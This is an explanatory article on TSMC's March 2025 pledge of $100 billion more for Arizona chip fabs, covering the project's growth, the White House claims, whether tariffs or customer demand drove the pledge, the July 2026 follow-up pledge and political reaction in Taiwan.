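# TSMC's March 2025 pledge of $100 billion more for chip factories in Arizona

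## What did TSMC announce at the White House in March 2025?

On 3 March 2025 C.C. Wei, chairman and chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), appeared with President Donald Trump at the White House and said his company would invest another $100 billion in Arizona. The money was to pay for three more chip factories, two plants that finish chips and a research center. TSMC was already building a $65 billion project in Phoenix, so the pledge raised its total planned investment in the state to $165 billion.

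### Foundries, fabs and process nodes

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs processors that train and run AI models, and Apple designs the chips in its phones. Neither has a factory that can make them, so both send their designs to TSMC. In 2024, customers headquartered in North America accounted for 70 percent of TSMC's total revenue. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, accounted for 51 percent of the total.

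A chip factory is called a fab. Over a couple of months, its machines build transistors and wiring, layer by layer, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Chipmakers group their manufacturing methods into generations, or process nodes. The relevant TSMC nodes, from oldest to newest, are N4, N3, N2 and A16. The press usually calls the first three 4, 3 and 2 nanometer, though nothing on an N3 chip has to measure three nanometers. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and does the same work on less power, which is why designers of AI processors want a recent one. N4 is a refinement of TSMC's 5-nanometer generation, so the same fab may be described as a "4nm" or a "5nm" plant.

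Few companies can make chips on recent nodes, and TSMC makes most of those chips, nearly all in Taiwan. A 2024 column carried by TechCentral put Taiwan's share of the global semiconductor market at less than a quarter, but its share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 percent. Days after the White House ceremony, Hui He of the research firm Omdia said in Fortune (2025) that TSMC still did 90 percent of its 5-nanometer production and all of its 3-nanometer production in Taiwan.

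An AI processor needs a great deal of memory very close by, because it would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. After the silicon is made, advanced packaging joins the finished chips and memory into one dense unit. In the version that TSMC calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and several stacks of memory sit side by side on a slice of silicon with extremely fine wiring, and that slice sits on a base that connects to the circuit board. In March 2025 TSMC's Phoenix fab could make the silicon for an AI processor, but TSMC had no plant in the United States that could package it this way, so the silicon had to go to Taiwan for TSMC to finish it. The new pledge included two facilities to do this packaging in Arizona.

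### From $12 billion to $165 billion

The Arizona project began in May 2020, during Trump's first term, when TSMC (2020) announced that it intended to build a single 5-nanometer fab there with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024, and the fab would employ over 1,600 people. TSMC put the cost at about $12 billion from 2021 to 2029. That figure was "total spending", which included more than capital expenditure, while the 2024 figure of $65 billion was capital expenditure alone, so the totals used to show the project's growth are not strictly comparable.

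The second step came in December 2022, at a ceremony in Phoenix attended by President Joe Biden to mark the arrival of the first production machines. TSMC (2022) said that it had started building a second fab, for 3-nanometer chips, and that the first would use N4. Together, the two fabs would cost about $40 billion and make over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. TSMC did not give a separate cost for each fab, so the extra $28 billion is not necessarily the price of the second.

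In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which gives grants and tax credits for building chip factories in the United States. In April 2024 TSMC announced a third Arizona fab, for 2-nanometer or newer chips, and added 2-nanometer production to its plans for the second (TSMC, 2024). This raised its planned investment in Arizona to more than $65 billion. On the same day, TSMC and the Department of Commerce signed preliminary, non-binding terms for a grant of up to $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion under the act.

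The grant became final on 15 November 2024, ten days after Trump won his second election. The department would pay it out in stages as TSMC reached project milestones, according to NIST, the Commerce agency that houses the CHIPS program. Axios' *Biden administration finalizes $6.6 billion TSMC award* (2024) explained that a final award of this kind is a contract the government cannot undo without cause. A senior official expected TSMC to receive at least $1 billion by the end of 2024.

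The final award also came with a revised plan for the site. NIST listed 4- and 5-nanometer production at the first fab, 3-nanometer at the second from 2028, and 2-nanometer and A16 at the third by the end of the decade. The 2-nanometer work had moved from the second fab to the third since April, a change that Wccftech's *TSMC Wins $6.6 Billion In US Funding To Develop Latest Chips* (2024) noted. TSMC says high-volume production of N4 chips at the first fab began in the fourth quarter of 2024.

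TSMC also planned to apply for a federal tax credit of up to 25 percent of its qualified capital expenditure in Arizona, which was probably worth more than the grant. The credit would come to at most about $16 billion, if the whole $65 billion qualified. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the White House audience in 2025 that America had given TSMC "10 percent of the money" under Biden, which was about right for the grant but left out the loans and the credit.

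The March 2025 pledge was larger than all the earlier ones combined. It doubled the number of planned fabs from three to six and added packaging and research facilities, which the Arizona plan had lacked. TSMC gave no breakdown of the $100 billion. If the three new fabs cost the same as the first three, which average about $22 billion each, they would take about $65 billion and leave about $35 billion for the other facilities.

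### What the pledge contained

At the ceremony, Trump said that TSMC would invest "at least" $100 billion (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment and an Exchange With Reporters*). Wei then listed three new fabs in addition to the three already promised, two advanced packaging plants and, "most important, an R&D center". He thanked Trump for his support in 2020, and said TSMC probably could not have done it without the support of Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, whom he also thanked.

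The company's release, dated 4 March because it came out in Taiwan, has the same list and adds forecasts. TSMC (2025) predicted that the larger project would provide 40,000 jobs in construction over the next four years, as well as tens of thousands in chip manufacturing and research. It also expected more than $200 billion of indirect economic output in Arizona and the rest of the country over the next ten years.

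These forecasts are hard to check. For its 2024 plan to build three fabs, TSMC credited its estimate of more than 20,000 construction jobs to the Greater Phoenix Economic Council, a local development group, and specified that the number counted everyone who works on the site at some point. In the 2025 release, TSMC did not credit an analyst for its estimate of 40,000 construction jobs or define the number. The earlier plan projected about 6,000 permanent jobs for three fabs, and the site employed just over 3,000 people in March 2025. "Tens of thousands" would be a big increase, even with six fabs, and may include jobs outside TSMC. When a reporter pressed Trump for a number, he said "20-, 25,000 jobs" and predicted that it would grow.

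### Three claims from the day

Trump said the money would build "five cutting-edge fabrication facilities". He had evidently counted the two packaging plants with the three fabs and left out the research center. The mistake is easy to make, and Wei himself called the packaging plants "packaging fab" a few minutes later. The White House's *Another Historic Investment Secured Under President Trump* quotes Trump without correction, so someone who read only that page would expect eight fabs in Phoenix instead of the six TSMC had promised.

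Trump said that TSMC's investment, together with "a couple of others", would bring the United States to "close to 40 percent of the market". The claim is hard to interpret because he gave no year or source and did not say whether he meant all chips or only advanced ones.

The nearest independent forecast is far lower than Trump's 40 percent. *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025), which the market-research firm TrendForce published two days after the ceremony, puts the American share of advanced capacity at 22 percent in 2030 and Taiwan's at 58 percent. That forecast ends before the new fabs would add much, because TrendForce did not expect them to start mass production until after 2030. A later estimate from TrendForce's work, reported by SemiMedia (2025), has the American plants supplying 6 percent of TSMC's total output in 2035 and Taiwan more than 80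 percent. It covers old and new nodes together, so it understates the American share of advanced chips. Neither estimate leads to 40 percent, and most of that share would have to come from the "couple of others" Trump mentioned.

The United States did once make close to 40 percent of the world's chips. Its share by volume fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures in Fortune. When Biden announced the final grant in November 2024, he said that the country once made "nearly 40%" of the world's chips. Perhaps Trump had heard the statistic and turned it into a forecast. In mid-2026 he was still predicting shares of this size. Fox Business' *Trump says Taiwan is doubling the size of chipmaking plant in Arizona* reports a prediction of 50 percent by the end of his term, and *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production*,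 by Chen, Lien and colleagues, reports one of 40 to 60 percent.

The third claim, that this was the largest foreign direct investment in American history, varied by source. Trump said in his remarks that it was "among the largest". The White House page described the new $100 billion as the largest. TSMC called the whole $165 billion project the "largest single foreign direct investment in U.S. history".

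TSMC strengthened its claim over time. In 2022 it called the project "one of the largest" such investments, and in 2024 it called it the largest "in a greenfield project", meaning one where the foreign company builds or expands a business instead of buying one. In 2025 it dropped the word "greenfield". That qualification was important because foreign investors mostly buy existing businesses. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2024* (2025) gives a first estimate of $151.0 billion in new foreign investment in 2024, of which only $8.1 billion was greenfield.

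TSMC's version of the record claim is believable as a statement about announced plans. Its $165 billion total is more than all foreign investors together spent on new investments in 2024, although that compares a plan running over many years with a single year's spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026) reports that all the greenfield projects foreign investors began in 2025 had combined planned budgets of $66.1 billion, including future years. The bureau therefore cannot have counted all of TSMC's $100 billion pledge as a project begun that year, possibly because TSMC had yet to start most of the new facilities.

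### How firm was it?

Trump told the audience that TSMC would invest the money "over the next short period of time", and Wei said "we are going to invest". TSMC was more careful in its written release, where it announced its "intention to expand" and wrote that the total "is expected to reach" $165 billion. In the same release, Wei mentioned "needed government support and strong customer partnerships" alongside the plan.

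It is unclear what support he needed. It could have been the tax credit, or relief from the tariffs, which Lutnick said at the ceremony were TSMC's reason for coming. *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S* (Tang and Price, 2025) reported that day that Trump had said companies like TSMC do not need federal tax incentives. The condition was not new, since in 2020 TSMC had called American investment policies "crucial to the success of this project", two years before the CHIPS Act supplied some. Taiwan's government also had a say. The 2024 release ends with a reminder that foreign investments may need regulatory approval there, but the 2025 release has no such line.

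Later official language made the pledge sound firmer than this. When TSMC promised a further $100 billion in July 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) said that TSMC had "agreed" in March 2025 to expand its "commitment". The March 2025 announcement set out no terms comparable to those of the November 2024 award, which was an agreement to pay TSMC for meeting milestones.

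TSMC also used the word "intention" when it announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and that fab was making chips in volume by the end of 2024, so the word alone is weak evidence that TSMC might not follow through. The level of detail, which differed between the two announcements, is more informative.

| Announcement | Node for the new fabs | Start of production | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, first fab | 5 nanometer | 2024 | 20,000 wafers a month |
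| December 2022, second fab | 3 nanometer | 2026 | over 600,000 wafers a year, with the first fab |
| April 2024, third fab | 2 nanometer or newer | by the end of the decade | not given |
| March 2025, fourth to sixth fabs | not given | not given | not given |

Some of this vagueness is normal, because a company knows less about its sixth fab than about its first. But what TSMC said in March 2025 gave no basis for judging whether the new fabs were late or a generation behind.

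TSMC's release gives no period for the spending. It mentions four years in reference to the 40,000 construction jobs, but some readers took this as a deadline for the investment, including TechSpot, which wrote of a "$165 billion investment across four years". That schedule is also improbable because it would require TSMC to spend about $41 billion a year in Arizona, when the company expected its worldwide capital expenditure to be between $38 billion and $42 billion in 2025.

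## Was the pledge driven by tariffs or by customer demand?

Trump and his officials said the threat of tariffs had brought TSMC to the White House, while TSMC credited its American customers. Demand for AI chips could explain why TSMC wanted more fabs, but not why it would build them in Arizona, where its costs are higher, instead of in Taiwan. The threat of tariffs could explain the location, but TSMC would be unlikely to build three fabs without customers for their chips.

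### The case for tariffs

In February 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of 25 percent or more on imported chips, and TSMC made its pledge within weeks. *Taiwan hails TSMC's $100B move as 'historic moment' for US ties*, an AFP story published by Daily Sabah, noted the sequence. At the ceremony, Lutnick said TSMC was coming because "they can avoid paying tariffs" (*Remarks by Secretary Lutnick on TSMC Investment Announcement*). Trump told reporters that chips made in Taiwan and sent to America would face a tariff of "25 percent or 30 percent or 50 percent", or whatever the number might be "someday". He said that by building in Arizona, Wei "has no tariffs". The United States had not yet imposed the chip tariff both men were describing.

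Trump gave a blunter account on 8 April, at a Republican congressional campaign event where he was attacking Biden's grant to TSMC. According to *The Biden administration gave TSMC billions to build its semiconductors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), he claimed that all he had done was tell the company to build in America or pay a tax of "25, maybe 50, maybe 75, maybe 100%". TSMC declined to comment. This is weak evidence of what Trump actually told Wei, since he had a strong reason to make his method look cheaper than Biden's. But he had made the threat in public, so TSMC certainly knew about it.

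The timing is better evidence that tariffs mattered. When TSMC signed its final grant agreement in November 2024, it was planning three Arizona fabs, and AI chips were already its main source of growth. Less than four months later it was planning six. The most obvious change in between was the new administration. The tariff threat may have caused the investment, or TSMC may have announced it early to please the new president but would have made the same announcement later anyway.

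If TSMC made the pledge to win a tariff exemption, it did not get a firm one in March. The Taipei Times reported that Peter Cleveland, a TSMC senior vice president, said at a Washington think tank on 28 March that the company was still discussing chip tariffs with the White House. "And they're listening," he added. TSMC did not know what would be in the large set of new tariffs that Trump was due to announce the following Wednesday.

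TSMC also wanted other things from Washington. Cleveland said the company needed government help, including an environmental permit, before it could start its third fab. Trump had floated faster permits for companies that invested at least $1 billion, according to CBS News' *Trump announces Taiwanese chip giant's $100 billion investment in U.S*.

Intel, an American chipmaker, was struggling to win outside customers for its factories, and news outlets reported in early 2025 that Trump's officials wanted TSMC to help run them. TrendForce's *TSMC Scales up U.S. Investment with $100B More* (2025) mentioned rumors that TSMC would acquire them. On TSMC's April earnings call, Wei said the company was not discussing a joint venture or technology licensing with any other company. His denial covered only talks between companies, so officials may still have raised the idea with TSMC earlier. If they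 did, TSMC may have preferred to satisfy them by spending $100 billion on its own factories, because it would not have to share its technology with a competitor. There is no direct evidence that TSMC reasoned this way.

### The case for demand

In Taipei on 6 March, three days after the ceremony, Wei said that large customer demand was behind the expansion and that the Arizona production lines were "fully booked" for the next three years, according to Yang (2025), in *Taiwan lauds TSMC investment as 'historic moment' for US relations*. TVBS News' *C.C. Wei* (2025) reports that the lines would be full by 2026 and that customers had already booked 2027. Wei also said that TSMC was not expanding to obtain subsidies. He was speaking at the presidential office beside President Lai Ching-te, who denied that the United States had applied pressure, so it would have been awkward for Wei to give a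 different explanation there.

The claim about bookings is specific, and the chairman of a listed company would be taking a risk if he invented it. But in March 2025 TSMC had only one Arizona fab in production and did not expect the second to start until 2028, so customers had booked the output of a single fab. That was a good reason to finish the second and third fabs quickly, but a weaker reason to promise a fourth, fifth and sixth. TrendForce did not expect those three to start mass production until after 2030, so TSMC had to rely on forecasts of demand for them.

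The bookings also do not show why customers wanted chips from Arizona. They may have wanted a supplier outside Taiwan in case of war or an earthquake, or they may have been worried about tariffs. If tariffs were the reason, Trump's threat influenced TSMC by increasing customer demand for Arizona chips, and he and Wei could both be right.

Some evidence from before the tariff threats supports Wei's case. In May 2021, a Reuters story in the Taipei Times reported that TSMC was planning up to five more fabs in Arizona beyond the one it had announced. One of the story's three anonymous sources said TSMC had made sure there was room for six when it obtained the land. TSMC said publicly only that it had acquired "a large piece of land" for flexibility, and that further expansion would depend on costs, efficiency and customer demand.

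In 2021, Reuters reported that TSMC was planning six fabs in Arizona. The March 2025 pledge brought the planned total to the same number, so Trump's tariff threat cannot have been the origin of the idea. The threat could still have led TSMC to commit to fabs it had treated as optional. A TSMC supplier had told Reuters that all six would come within three years, but three years later TSMC had announced only three. Politics also played a part in the 2021 plan. Another source, who had direct knowledge of it, said of the expansion that "the United States requested it", and the Biden administration was then preparing to offer chipmakers money. The Reuters report is good evidence that tariffs were not the sole cause, but it does not show that TSMC would have expanded this much without government involvement.

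### Who would pay a chip tariff?

Importers pay tariffs, and TSMC is often not the importer. A typical AI processor goes from TSMC's plants in Taiwan to another company, which builds it into a server, and whoever imports the server into the US pays the duty. The same is true of chips in phones. A tariff that covers only chips imported on their own would miss many of TSMC's most valuable products.

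In April 2025, Trump set a tariff rate of 32 percent for Taiwan but exempted semiconductors. Quiroz-Gutierrez explained that chips installed in electronics abroad still faced the tariff on the country that exported the finished product. Trump paused the higher rates within a week, leaving a 10 percent base rate for most countries, and soon exempted many computers and smartphones as well.

A chip tariff would affect TSMC mainly through its customers. Wei said in 2025 that TSMC was partly insulated as an exporter, but that tariffs could raise prices and reduce demand, according to the news site t.media. Customers might also ask TSMC to share the cost.

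An exemption could take two forms, and they differ a lot in value. The first would cover only chips made in America. A customer that would owe $250 in duty on a $1,000 chip from Taiwan should be willing to pay up to $250 more for the same chip from Phoenix, which would help TSMC recover its higher American costs. Packaging complicates this, because a chip sent from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging has to come back across the border. That gave TSMC another reason to want packaging plants in Arizona.

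The second form would reward a company that builds in America by exempting chips it still makes abroad. TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, so this would be worth far more to its customers. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that the US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion in six months. That is an upper limit, because some of the equipment might fall outside a tariff and much of its value is not in TSMC's chips. Even a fraction of it would be large compared with a $100 billion investment spread over many years, although the savings would go to the importers first.

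### What happened to the tariff

In April 2025 the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into chip imports under Section 232, which lets the president set tariffs on national security grounds. *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, says the department never precisely defined the inquiry's scope but mentioned everything from bare wafers to leading-edge chips and the machines that make them. In August, with the inquiry still open, Trump said he would impose a tariff of about 100 percent on imported chips but exempt companies that were building in the United States or had committed to do so. He did not put the 100 percent rate into effect.

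Lutnick delivered his report on 22 December 2025, and Trump acted on it by signing a proclamation on 14 January 2026. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced computing chips and products containing them, but exempted imports for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) summarized the tariff as covering a narrow set of goods that are not intended for use in the United States. The tariff would apply to very little of what TSMC's American customers buy for their own data centers.

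The proclamation also contains a plan for a second phase. Lutnick recommended that the government put a "significant" tariff on chips more broadly once trade negotiations had concluded, with preferential treatment for companies investing in American production. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) said Trump might do this "in the near future".

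Taiwan negotiated its terms for the second phase in advance. Under a deal that the two sides' representative offices signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies would make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in the United States, and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. A credit guarantee is a promise to cover a loan if the borrower fails to repay, so it is not itself an investment. The department blurred this distinction in July, when it described the guarantees as "$250 billion of additional Taiwan investment".

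In return, the United States limited its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent and promised duty-free quotas for chips. During the approved construction period, a Taiwanese company building new American capacity can import chips free of Section 232 duties, up to 2.5 times the capacity it plans to add. After it finishes, the multiple falls to 1.5. The fact sheet does not specify how capacity is measured, but if officials measure it in wafers, a company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterward. A company would lose part of its quota each time it completed a fab, and could make up the loss by starting another.

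These quotas have no practical value until there is a broader tariff to be exempt from. The final rates and quotas were still unsettled in January, according to Focus Taiwan. In June, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chun, said she had asked the American side to settle the quotas and a list of exemptions before the tariff took effect. Until they were settled, she said of the tariff, "the later the better" (CNA, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), in Chinese). DIGITIMES's *關稅不確定性雖排除 AI轉運新規恐成新變數？* (2026) gives Taiwan's terms as zero duty within the quota and 15 percent above it, with no other duties added.

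By early December 2026 Trump had still not imposed the broader tariff, and the narrow one from January remained in force. Lutnick had to give him an update on data-center chips by 1 July, which could lead Trump to end the exemption. The update was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan also cited an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association represents technology companies that would have to pay, so the estimate is probably high.

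On 2 September Lutnick said the administration was still working on a "targeted, thoughtful" policy. "If you build here, you don't pay," he said in an interview reported in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The administration was also considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and servers, which would close the gap that lets TSMC's chips avoid chip tariffs by entering the US inside other products.

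Other tariffs have mostly excluded TSMC's chips. In July the United States announced a 10 percent duty on certain Taiwanese goods under Section 301, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* (2026) reported that a later proposal under the same law, due for a hearing in January 2027, would set a rate of up to 15 percent for Taiwan but exempt semiconductors, computers and servers. Trump also ordered a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, from 4 December 2026. Chip-related companies with American investments can get exemptions, according to Chuang's *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (2026).

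For 21 months after the pledge, Trump left most of the chips that TSMC's customers use in America free of the tariff he had threatened. If tariffs influenced TSMC in March 2025, they did so as a threat. Trump may have held back partly to reward companies that were building, so the lack of a broad tariff since then does not show that the threat was empty. TSMC had time to reconsider its pledge, but it promised more instead.

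### The second $100 billion

On 16 July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which raised its planned investment there to $265 billion. The money would pay for four more fabs to make chips of the 2-nanometer generation or newer. The Commerce Department counted 12 plants in all, which matches ten fabs and the two packaging plants from March 2025. Wei said the money would also go to advanced packaging facilities, so either the count omits some of them or TSMC had not yet decided how many to build.

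The U.S. government and TSMC again explained the decision differently. The Department of Commerce presented it as a "result of the historic deal" with Taiwan. In the same release, Wei thanked the administration but said the investment was "to support the strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) pointed out that Trump had said on 1 July that TSMC was going to double its Arizona operations, two weeks before the company confirmed anything. He had probably heard about the plan from TSMC or from his own negotiators, which suggests the government was involved before the announcement.

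The evidence for demand was much stronger than in March 2025. TSMC reported a record quarterly profit, up 77 percent from a year earlier, and Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, according to Chan (2026), in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion to help the U.S*. It also raised its worldwide capital spending budget for 2026 by $8 billion, to between $60 billion and $64 billion. TSMC planned 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, which it would not have needed if it were expanding only to please Trump, since building them would earn it no American tariff relief.

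But the political incentive was also clearer than before. Taiwan had promised $250 billion of investment, most of which would have to come from TSMC, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government plans tariff exemptions for TSMC* noted. Four more fabs would also increase the capacity on which TSMC's duty-free quota depends. The second pledge therefore does not clearly separate the effects of the two proposed causes, because both had grown stronger since the first pledge.

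TSMC's second pledge weakens the simplest version of Trump's story, in which the size of the threat determined the size of the investment. In 2025 he claimed to have threatened TSMC with a rate of up to 100 percent. In 2026, after Taiwan had negotiated much milder terms, TSMC promised the same amount again. Asked whether TSMC would spend the new money over three years or five, Wei would not give a timetable and said the schedule mostly "depends on the market situation and our customers' demand". If that is right, the trade deal may have influenced how much TSMC promised to build in Arizona, but the pace of construction will depend on orders.

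## How did Taiwan react?

Within a day, Taiwan's opposition accused the government of giving away the country's best industry for little in return. Fu Kun-chi leads the lawmakers of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party. He asked where Taiwan's security would be if TSMC became the "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company", according to Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries* (2025). Former president Ma Ying-jeou, also of the KMT, wrote on Facebook that the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) was "selling TSMC" to Trump as a "protection fee". Liu and Chang's *Fear and resignation after 'world's most powerful company' pays Trump* also quotes Fred Lin, a finance worker who agreed that it was a protection fee but did not seem to mind, asking, "Who doesn't pay protection fees to the US?"

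The complaint was mostly fair in March 2025, because Taiwan had received no tariff exemption or new American security commitment in return for the pledge. That same week, a Pentagon nominee said Taiwan should spend about 10 percent of its GDP on defense, when Lai had just promised a little over 3 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan’s president insists TSMC’s $100 billion U.S. chip investment wasn’t because of* (2025). The January 2026 trade deal gave Taiwan lower tariffs, but in exchange for promises of much more investment.

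Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, thought TSMC had given up little. He wrote that the company could adjust its spending to future conditions because the pledge had so few details.

Lev Nachman, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, told Yang that people talk of TSMC abandoning Taiwan only when it expands in the United States, not in Japan or China. He concluded that the critics aimed to spread distrust of America. He may be right about their motive, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defense, so a factory there raises a question about that defense that a factory in Japan does not.

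### What the polls found

The public was evenly split. The Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation (TPOF) interviewed 1,079 adults by telephone from 10 to 12 March and asked whether they were glad to see TSMC's decision to invest in the United States. The 43.8 percent who were not glad fell short of a majority and, with a sampling error of about three points, were not clearly ahead, although TPOF's *March 2025 Public Opinion Poll* (2025) calls them a "slim majority". The foundation's full report in Chinese, *國際情勢巨變下的台灣政局* (游, 2025), breaks the answers down by party.

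| Supporters of | Glad | Not glad | Helps US ties | Does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPP (ruling) | 63% | 25% | 83% | 13% |
| KMT | 23% | 73% | 39% | 59% |
| Taiwan People's Party | 34% | 61% | 48% | 50% |
| No party | 33% | 42% | 55% | 31% |
| All adults | 42.8% | 43.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% |

At least 19 percent of those interviewed thought the investment would help relations with the United States but did not say they were glad about it. This is roughly what you would expect if many people saw the investment as a protection fee.

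Taiwanese people objected much more strongly to exporting technology than to exporting factories. In a poll released a week before the pledge, 84.8 percent opposed transferring TSMC's 2-nanometer process to the United States (Lu, 2025, *Majority in Taiwan opposes TSMC tech transfer to U.S.*). TSMC had announced ten months earlier that it would make 2-nanometer chips in Arizona, so perhaps many respondents did not know about the plan. In April, after Trump announced his tariffs, 57 percent of respondents in a poll reported by TVBS News wanted TSMC to pause its American investment until tariff policy was clearer, and 29 percent wanted it to continue.

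### The 6 March press conference

Lai and Wei tried to calm the public at a joint press conference in Taipei on 6 March. Lai said his government "did not face pressure from the United States" over the investment. That could be true even if Trump threatened TSMC directly, as he claimed a month later.

Wei repeated that customer demand was the reason and said TSMC would still build 11 production lines in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *TSMC to build 11 production lines in Taiwan as planned* (2025). It is unclear exactly what he was promising. Yang understood him to mean 11 new lines that year, while Taiwan News reported that Lai spoke of 11 fabs without giving a date. It is therefore hard to tell whether TSMC has fully kept the promise, but it has continued to build in Taiwan. At the end of March 2025, a TSMC executive said a new 2-nanometer fab there would start volume production in the second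 half of the year, according to Fidelity's *TSMC affirms commitment to Taiwan with new domestic fab amid overseas expansion*. In July 2026, the company was planning 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

Wei also gave an assurance that TSMC would keep developing its next generations of technology in Taiwan, where it had 10,000 people working on 1-nanometer chips, and that this work would remain ten times the size of the American operation. This still allowed TSMC to build the research center it had just promised Arizona. There is no sign that TSMC has broken the assurance, although outsiders would find it hard to tell which site had developed a given technology.

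Lai promised to supply TSMC with the land, water, electricity and workers it needed to expand in Taiwan. Wei had asked him for help finding land. The KMT was still not satisfied, and its chairman, Eric Chu, said the investment would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", according to FTV News' *TSMC’s key technologies will stay in Taiwan* (2025).

### Does Arizona weaken the silicon shield?

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips helps protect the island from attack. China would lose a supplier if it started a war, and the United States would have a strong reason to stop China from taking the factories. Global Voices' *Chipmaker giant TSMC's USD 100 billion U.S. investment deal unnerves many Taiwanese* (2025) describes only the American reason. Fabs in Arizona could weaken that reason, but they would do little to reduce China's own dependence on Taiwan.

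Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, responded by citing a private forecast that more than 80 percent of TSMC's total capacity would still be in Taiwan in 2035, according to Lu (2025), in *Taiwan premier reassures on TSMC’s local investment plans*. But the United States depends on Taiwan mainly for the newest chips. Around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona once the company completes the fabs it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city gives this figure as background to the July 2026 pledge, so it may not count the four fabs that TSMC added that day, in which case the share could end up higher.

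Even if Arizona made 30 percent of TSMC's newest chips, the United States would still depend on Taiwan. If North American customers buy 70 percent of those chips, the same as their share of TSMC's 2024 revenue, and Arizona sells only to them, its fabs would meet about 43 percent of their needs. A war over Taiwan would then cut off more than half of the United States' supply from TSMC, compared with nearly all of it today. Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said in July 2026 that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). He is probably right, but the United States could have less reason to defend Taiwan long before its own capacity caught up.

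At the White House ceremony, a reporter asked Trump whether the project could minimize the impact on America if China isolated or took Taiwan. "I can't say 'minimize'," Trump replied. "That would be a catastrophic event, obviously." He added that the United States would at least have "a very big part" of the chip business at home. Both sides in Taiwan could cite this answer. Trump still regarded the loss of Taiwan as a catastrophe, which the silicon shield depends on, but he also valued the Arizona fabs as insurance against that loss, as the KMT had feared.

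Some analysts think Taiwan's safety never depended on the shield. Min-yen Chiang, of a government-funded think tank in Taipei, noted that President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in 1950 to deter a Chinese invasion. "Taiwan then had no semiconductor industry at all," he told Liu and Chang. The example shows that America can have other reasons to defend Taiwan, but it is less helpful for judging how much chips matter to a president who talks about alliances in terms of payment.

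Others argue that the investment strengthens Taiwan's ties with America. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said Taipei saw it as "an insurance policy". He reasoned that the shield works only if America is willing to act on it, so Taiwan should make good chips in the United States to maintain that willingness, but keep the newest generation at home as "one more card to play". Nachman thought the pledge would help convince Trump's officials that Taiwan was serious about the friendship. Focus Taiwan reported that Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, called the second $100 billion a "powerful signal" of trust, though an American diplomat would be expected to praise the investment.

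Lai made his own case for the project on 18 March 2025, when he told Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, that it was the "best model" for a "non-red" supply chain, one without Chinese suppliers (Bodeen (2025), in *Taiwan’s president praises TSMC’s $165 billion pledge to build semiconductor foundries*). Such a supply chain would give Taiwan and the United States a shared interest in keeping China out. But it would depend less on Taiwan as more of it was built in Arizona, so Lai's argument does not fully answer the KMT's.

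There is little evidence so far that the investment has made American protection more certain. In May 2026 Trump called Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" with China (Mistreanu, 2026). A Taiwanese retiree, Tammy Chao, had told Liu and Chang in March 2025 that he might treat Taiwan as a bargaining chip. One remark is weak evidence of what Trump would do in a war, and he might have made it even without the Arizona fabs.

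Polls show little sign that Taiwanese people felt reassured. In TPOF's March 2025 poll, 39 percent believed that America would send troops if China attacked, up nine points since November, while 52 percent did not. Chung's *Trump effect?* reports that half still doubted it in a later poll.

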